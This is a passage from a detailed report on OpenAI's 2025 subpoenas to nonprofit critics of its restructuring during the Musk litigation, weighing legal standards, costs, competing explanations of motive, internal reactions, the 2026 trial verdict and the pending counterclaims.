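Page conceded more to OpenAI than most critics did. He wrote that there is no general right to know who funds one's critics, but that OpenAI's counterclaims gave it a right to evidence from third parties about harassment by Musk if its requests were narrow and well-founded. He thought they were neither. OpenAI's only apparent basis for suspecting the groups was that they opposed the restructuring, and he pointed out that Encode, LASST, The Midas Project and Ekō had all publicly criticized Musk. Their criticism makes a secret alliance with him less likely but doesn't rule it out.

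Page disclosed that he had worked with several of the subpoenaed groups on *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter against the restructuring, so he was not a neutral observer. But his legal standard is close to the one in *Perry*, and readers can check the requests against it themselves.

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that even the search for Musk's money was relevant to the lawsuit. He told Field that the relevance was "really hard" to see, given how speculative the links seemed. He went further than Page, and perhaps too far, because an alleged pattern of harassment gives OpenAI at least an argument for relevance. More persuasively, Grimmelmann said that Kwon's approach might suit a fight between two giant companies but was "really oppressive" when used on nonprofits. He suggested that OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay their legal fees. The Sedona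 Conference likewise suggests that a requesting party consider paying most or all of a recipient's compliance costs.

When Johnston sought legal advice, he learned that legal professionals considered the requests "unreasonable" and that he did not have to produce everything they asked for, according to Field. NBC News reported that other recipients also called their subpoenas overly broad.

### What the subpoenas cost

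Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin told Field had saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. Johnston also had to find a lawyer, and he said his group had taken in less than $75,000 the year before. Rule 45's protection against significant expense applies when a judge orders a recipient to produce documents, so it would not have helped much at this stage. Small groups usually bear the cost of having a lawyer write objections.

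The confidential material may have mattered more than the fees. The Midas Project had based parts of *The OpenAI Files* on private conversations with former employees and other people close to the company, and it held personal information about people who had signed its open letter. Full compliance would have given OpenAI all of this. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation thought OpenAI was trying to find out "what we're doing strategically". Courts have recognized this kind of harm. In one decision that Fisher cites, the court warned that a litigant could use an association's lobbying plans to gain an unfair political advantage over it.

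Johnston avoided handing over everything, but when he tried to buy legal coverage after the subpoena, every insurer turned him down, at least one of them explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. He called this "another way of constraining speech." Some advocates also feared for their credibility because the subpoenas implied they were working for Musk, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

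These accounts come from the recipients, but they are specific and fit what one would expect when a very large company makes legal demands of very small groups. They are good evidence that the subpoenas made criticizing OpenAI more expensive. It is harder to say how many people the subpoenas silenced, because anyone who decided to keep quiet would be unlikely to announce it. Calvin and Johnston became more prominent as critics, and Johnston wrote that the attempt "didn't work", though it might have if he had been less experienced.

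The costs are much weaker evidence of motive, because an honest but careless search for funding from Musk would have produced the same legal bills, and OpenAI did not control insurers' decisions.

### Whether OpenAI meant to intimidate

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, which had also campaigned against the restructuring, considered the subpoenas pure intimidation. Ray Seilie, a lawyer, thought OpenAI was sincerely looking for links to Musk, because it had asked for documents but not depositions, in which lawyers question a witness under oath.

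Seilie's reasoning is somewhat persuasive, since a company that mainly wanted to frighten Johnston could have questioned him for a day in a deposition. But a deposition would not clearly have been harsher than the demand for documents. Searching years of messages can take longer than a day, and the results would have exposed other people, including confidential sources. OpenAI's silence after Encode refused is also ambiguous. The company may have accepted the refusal, never much needed the documents, or achieved what it wanted just by sending the demand.

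Johnston suspected that OpenAI wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork while the attorneys general of California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the restructuring. The timing is consistent with that suspicion, but also with a simpler explanation, since Kwon wrote on October 10 that discovery had closed, and lawyers often send out requests late in discovery. Other critics blamed Lehane, a political operative with a reputation for aggressive tactics, but offered no evidence that he was involved in the subpoenas.

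Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired lawyers who are always this aggressive and failed to supervise them, which would fall somewhere between a sincere inquiry and a plan to harass. He wasn't sure this was better, because a client is responsible for what its lawyers do. The theory would explain why the requests oddly combined careful questions about Musk with demands for everything on SB 53. Zvi found it a plausible account of how the subpoenas came about, but thought OpenAI could no longer use it as an excuse after Kwon's response. Kwon defended the requests as normal when he could have said the lawyers had overstepped, which made them OpenAI's position regardless of who had drafted them.

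Page thought the subpoenas were either a fishing expedition or deliberate intimidation, and considered a fishing expedition the less bad of the two. The public evidence does not settle which they were. The requests about Musk look like a real inquiry. The broader requests suggest that OpenAI was at least indifferent to the burden on recipients, but nobody has produced a message or a witness showing that it wanted to scare them.

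### The reaction inside OpenAI

Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote in a thread on X on October 10 that the episode "doesn't seem great" and that saying so might endanger his career. He said the views were only his own. He praised Calvin for speaking up and warned that OpenAI must not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one."

Achiam objected that OpenAI could fight Musk with what was already public and could engage productively on SB 53. He did not argue that the subpoenas were illegal, and he agreed with Kwon that Musk was "out to get us". He compared the episode to what he considered the company's worst crisis, in 2024, when the public learned that OpenAI had threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity to stop them from criticizing it. The company backed down. Achiam concluded that OpenAI could lose the public's trust if it even *seemed*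 to be targeting "the little guy."

Achiam also said that power goes wrong through many small, borderline choices that nobody challenges, which is closer to Lee's theory than to Weissman's. But he gave no sign of having inside knowledge of the subpoenas, so his thread is evidence of how they looked to a senior employee, not of why OpenAI sent them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, suspected that almost nobody at the company knew about this sort of thing.

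Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board after it tried and failed to remove Altman in 2023, praised some of the company's safety work but condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics in their policy work." Her history with Altman is a reason to treat her criticism with some caution. That concern applies less to Robert Ross, a former foundation head whom OpenAI had chosen for a commission advising on its nonprofit. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the subpoenas were "distressing" and attributed them to the AI industry's "hyper competitive culture."

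Neither Altman nor Lehane is known to have replied publicly to Achiam. OpenAI referred Goldman to Kwon's first post, gave Field no comment before her article appeared, and did not answer the *Chronicle*'s questions in January 2026. Kwon had written in that post that OpenAI's staff were free to disagree with the company about regulation.

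## What came to light about the suspected links, October 2025 to December 2026

Kwon defended the subpoenas as a way to learn whether Musk or another competitor was funding or directing the groups that opposed the restructuring. By December 2026, no public evidence had emerged that any of the seven groups took money from Musk while campaigning against the restructuring. The suspicion was always weaker for some groups than for others, and for several the main evidence against it is their own denial.

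### Who had money from Musk

The Future of Life Institute is the only one of the seven with a documented history of funding from Musk. He gave it at least $10 million, the last of it in 2021, before he launched xAI and more than two years before he first sued OpenAI. OpenAI had not yet proposed its restructuring, so the money is very unlikely to have been payment for opposing it.

The gifts help explain why OpenAI's lawyers named the institute next to Musk and Meta in their requests to Encode. The institute makes grants to other organizations, and the lawyers may have suspected that it was passing Musk's money along. Even if it had passed some along, such an old gift would be weak evidence of who was directing the opposition in 2025. The institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, also doesn't talk like an ally of Musk. In Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026),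 he said "It's power" that was driving the fight between Musk and OpenAI, and doubted that love of humanity played any part.

Encode and The Midas Project have issued the most specific denials. Encode says that Musk does not fund it and that it has never spoken to him. It denied receiving money from him in its response to the subpoena, where a false statement would have been riskier than in a post on X. Its founder, Sneha Revanur, said that Encode respected OpenAI and wanted its mission to succeed, and she called any other suggestion "false and a distraction," according to The Decoder.

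Johnston also denies receiving any money from Musk or having any contact with him, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics’ Houses With Threats and Demands*. He added that his group had described Musk's management of xAI as bad enough to make OpenAI look "saintly in comparison." He put the group's income for the year before at less than $75,000, so any secret donation that year would have to be smaller than that. The figure is Johnston's own, but the group's tax filings could confirm it.

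Ekō and the San Francisco Foundation say that before OpenAI subpoenaed them, they had told it they had no ties to Musk. If so, they had already given the short denial that Kwon later suggested would settle the matter, and OpenAI subpoenaed them anyway. A company in a lawsuit does not have to accept a critic's denial. The main public evidence on whether LASST had ties to Musk is that it has openly opposed him.

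The public knows least about CANI. The Decoder lists it among the groups that deny ties to Musk or Meta, but reporting on the dispute has not identified its donors. The clue OpenAI cited was the name of the company that owned the chair's house, which no longer suggested a link once the homeowners explained it. That does not show that the suspicion was wrong, and O'Leary's complaint that the groups were evasive about their funders is stronger for CANI than for Encode or Midas.

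Outsiders can check the denials only in part. American charities have to make their annual tax returns public, but most are allowed to remove their donors' names. Musk's own foundation has to list the grants it makes, so OpenAI could have looked for direct gifts there without subpoenaing anyone. The best reason OpenAI had for asking the groups themselves is that a personal donation, or one made through an intermediary, might not appear in either record.

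The groups' denials also cover less than OpenAI asked about, because they mainly address Musk and Meta. A group could truthfully deny links to both and still have a donor with a stake in another competitor, though evidence of such a donor would not have helped OpenAI prove its counterclaims.

### What became of the subpoenas

Encode refused to produce documents. Johnston did not hand over everything OpenAI had asked for, and it is unclear whether he produced anything. The other five groups have not said publicly what, if anything, they gave the company.

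There is no public record of OpenAI asking a court to enforce any of the subpoenas to the nonprofits. Such a request could be easy to miss, because the company might have had to file it in a court near the recipient. But Calvin and Johnston had strong reason to publicize one, and neither is reported to have done so. Landymore's article about an interview Johnston gave the following year describes the original demands in detail but mentions no later attempt to enforce them.

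OpenAI had gone to court when Meta objected to its subpoena. It lost, which may be why it did not go to court over the nonprofits' objections. A judge who had just postponed discovery on the takeover bid was unlikely to order a three-person charity to hand over its messages about SB 53. OpenAI also had little time left, since Kwon wrote on October 10 that discovery had closed, eight days after the company served the Future of Life Institute.

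Kwon's remark that most of OpenAI's questions were still unanswered is true but incomplete. The groups had objected instead of answering, as the rules allow, and OpenAI apparently did not ask a judge to decide whether they had to answer. The subpoenas produced no public evidence of the suspected links, and no court is known to have ruled on the subpoenas' scope.

Since Kwon's posts, OpenAI has said little about the subpoenas. It has not publicly apologized for them or defended them more fully. Its executives kept accusing Musk of running a campaign against the company but stopped mentioning the nonprofits.

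### OpenAI's later accusations against Musk

On April 6, 2026, three weeks before the trial, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He asked them to investigate possible "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). In its counterclaims a year earlier, OpenAI had listed Musk's own letters to the same two offices as part of his harassment.

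According to Russell's *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*, Kwon's two main accusations were that Musk was directing the spread of false allegations about OpenAI and its leaders, and that Musk and Zuckerberg were colluding against the company. Lehane told Russell that the two men were trying to undermine a competitor and obstruct OpenAI's work for the public.

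For the first accusation, Kwon relied on an article published that day in *The New Yorker*. According to Russell's summary, it reported that Musk had hired investigators to gather damaging material on Altman, and that they tracked his flights and the parties he attended and pursued rumors about his private life. If the article is right, it is serious support for the view that Musk was running a hidden campaign, and it came from journalists rather than OpenAI's lawyers. It also makes Kwon's suspicion in 2025 look less paranoid than some of his critics thought.

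Public accounts of the letter give less evidence of collusion with Zuckerberg, reporting the accusation without proof. It was already on record that Musk had talked to Zuckerberg about the 2025 bid. Discussing a joint bid is a form of coordination between competitors, but it does not show that the two men worked together on attacks in the press. Neither Musk's nor Meta's spokespeople immediately answered Russell's questions. The office of Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said only that it was reviewing the letter, and neither state has announced an investigation.

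OpenAI makes the same case on a web page titled *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI*, which it has updated since the trial. It cites reports of a "smear campaign headed by Elon and his intermediaries" and says there is evidence that Musk repeatedly coordinated with Zuckerberg. It also lists Musk's lawsuits, a failed attempt to obtain OpenAI's source code, and a complaint that Brazil's competition regulator dismissed in May.

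None of this concerns the subpoenaed nonprofits. Russell mentions no link between Musk and any of the seven when describing the letter, and OpenAI names none of them on its page. This omission is striking because OpenAI presents the page as a collection of the facts and key events in its dispute with Musk, and proof that he had secretly paid for the opposition to the restructuring would have belonged near the top. OpenAI would have had less reason to leave out proof than a mere suspicion, which it might have omitted to avoid reviving an embarrassing story.

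Musk may well have hired investigators to look into Altman without giving anything to Encode. He could do everything in the reported campaign through his lawyers, his companies and people he paid directly. The campaign shows he was willing to act covertly, which makes covert donations somewhat more plausible, but evidence of any donations would have to come from elsewhere.

### The verdict

Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims. In April 2026 he dropped the fraud claims, and Gonzalez Rogers let him take only two claims to a jury trial, Fortune (2026) reported. He argued that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

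The trial began on April 27 and lasted three weeks. On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

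The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", and he was right to the extent that the merits remained undecided. OpenAI states on its web page that the courts have seen his "baseless lawsuits for what they are", which goes further than the finding that he missed a three-year deadline.

Musk's missed deadline also made the subject of the subpoenas irrelevant to the result. OpenAI won by arguing about what had happened, and what Musk knew, more than three years before he sued. Johnston had not yet founded The Midas Project then, and the campaign against the restructuring had not begun, so the nonprofits' files were unlikely to help with that defense.

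At the trial, Altman and Brockman attacked Musk's motives, arguing that he wanted to suppress a competitor and resented having failed to gain control of OpenAI. OpenAI also raised a defense of "unclean hands", the principle that a person who has acted wrongly in a matter may lose the right to certain remedies. As Law360 describes it, the defense rested on Musk's attempts to hire away OpenAI's employees for a rival AI business, although evidence that he had secretly paid advocacy groups would also have fit naturally there. The jurors never reached the defense.

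Published accounts of the trial mention no evidence that Musk funded the subpoenaed groups. However, these accounts cannot cover everything said in three weeks of testimony, and the judge had postponed the counterclaims, for which such evidence would have mattered most. The trial is therefore a weaker test of Kwon's suspicion than it first appears. Protesters gathered outside the courthouse daily with signs criticizing both sides, which showed that people could oppose OpenAI without supporting Musk.

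Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His lawyers were preparing to do so by late May (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*). No appeals court is reported to have ruled on the verdict by December 2026. OpenAI's statement that "the court has affirmed" the verdict probably refers to Gonzalez Rogers accepting the jury's finding. She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the date by which Musk should have sued was a question of fact (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Appeals courts are usually reluctant to overturn factual findings.

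### The counterclaims

The verdict did not resolve OpenAI's counterclaims alleging that Musk had made a sham bid and harassed the company more widely. Belanger reported that when Gonzalez Rogers postponed those counterclaims in August 2025, she noted that the events behind them had happened after the period covered by Musk's main claims.

On July 1, 2026, the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate Musk's antitrust claims, any counterclaims and everything else in the case without a final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Musk also won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims, although Swift and Wilts (2026) noted in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that the judge had been skeptical of them.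 A settlement could end the counterclaims without a court deciding whether Musk had run a campaign of harassment.

Musk formally answered OpenAI's April 2025 counterclaims in August 2026. He responded to 127 allegations and accused OpenAI of having unclean hands, according to MLex's *Musk replies to Altman's US counterclaims about OpenAI breakup, other disputes* (2026). The original counterclaims also had 127 paragraphs, which suggests that OpenAI had not since added an accusation about the nonprofits. If so, OpenAI has never formally alleged that Musk funded them, and he has never had to admit or deny it in this case.

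As of December 2026, that was the latest public development in the counterclaims. If the counterclaims go forward, OpenAI may get another chance to collect evidence about Musk's campaign, and could begin by asking him under oath whether he gave money to any of the seven groups.
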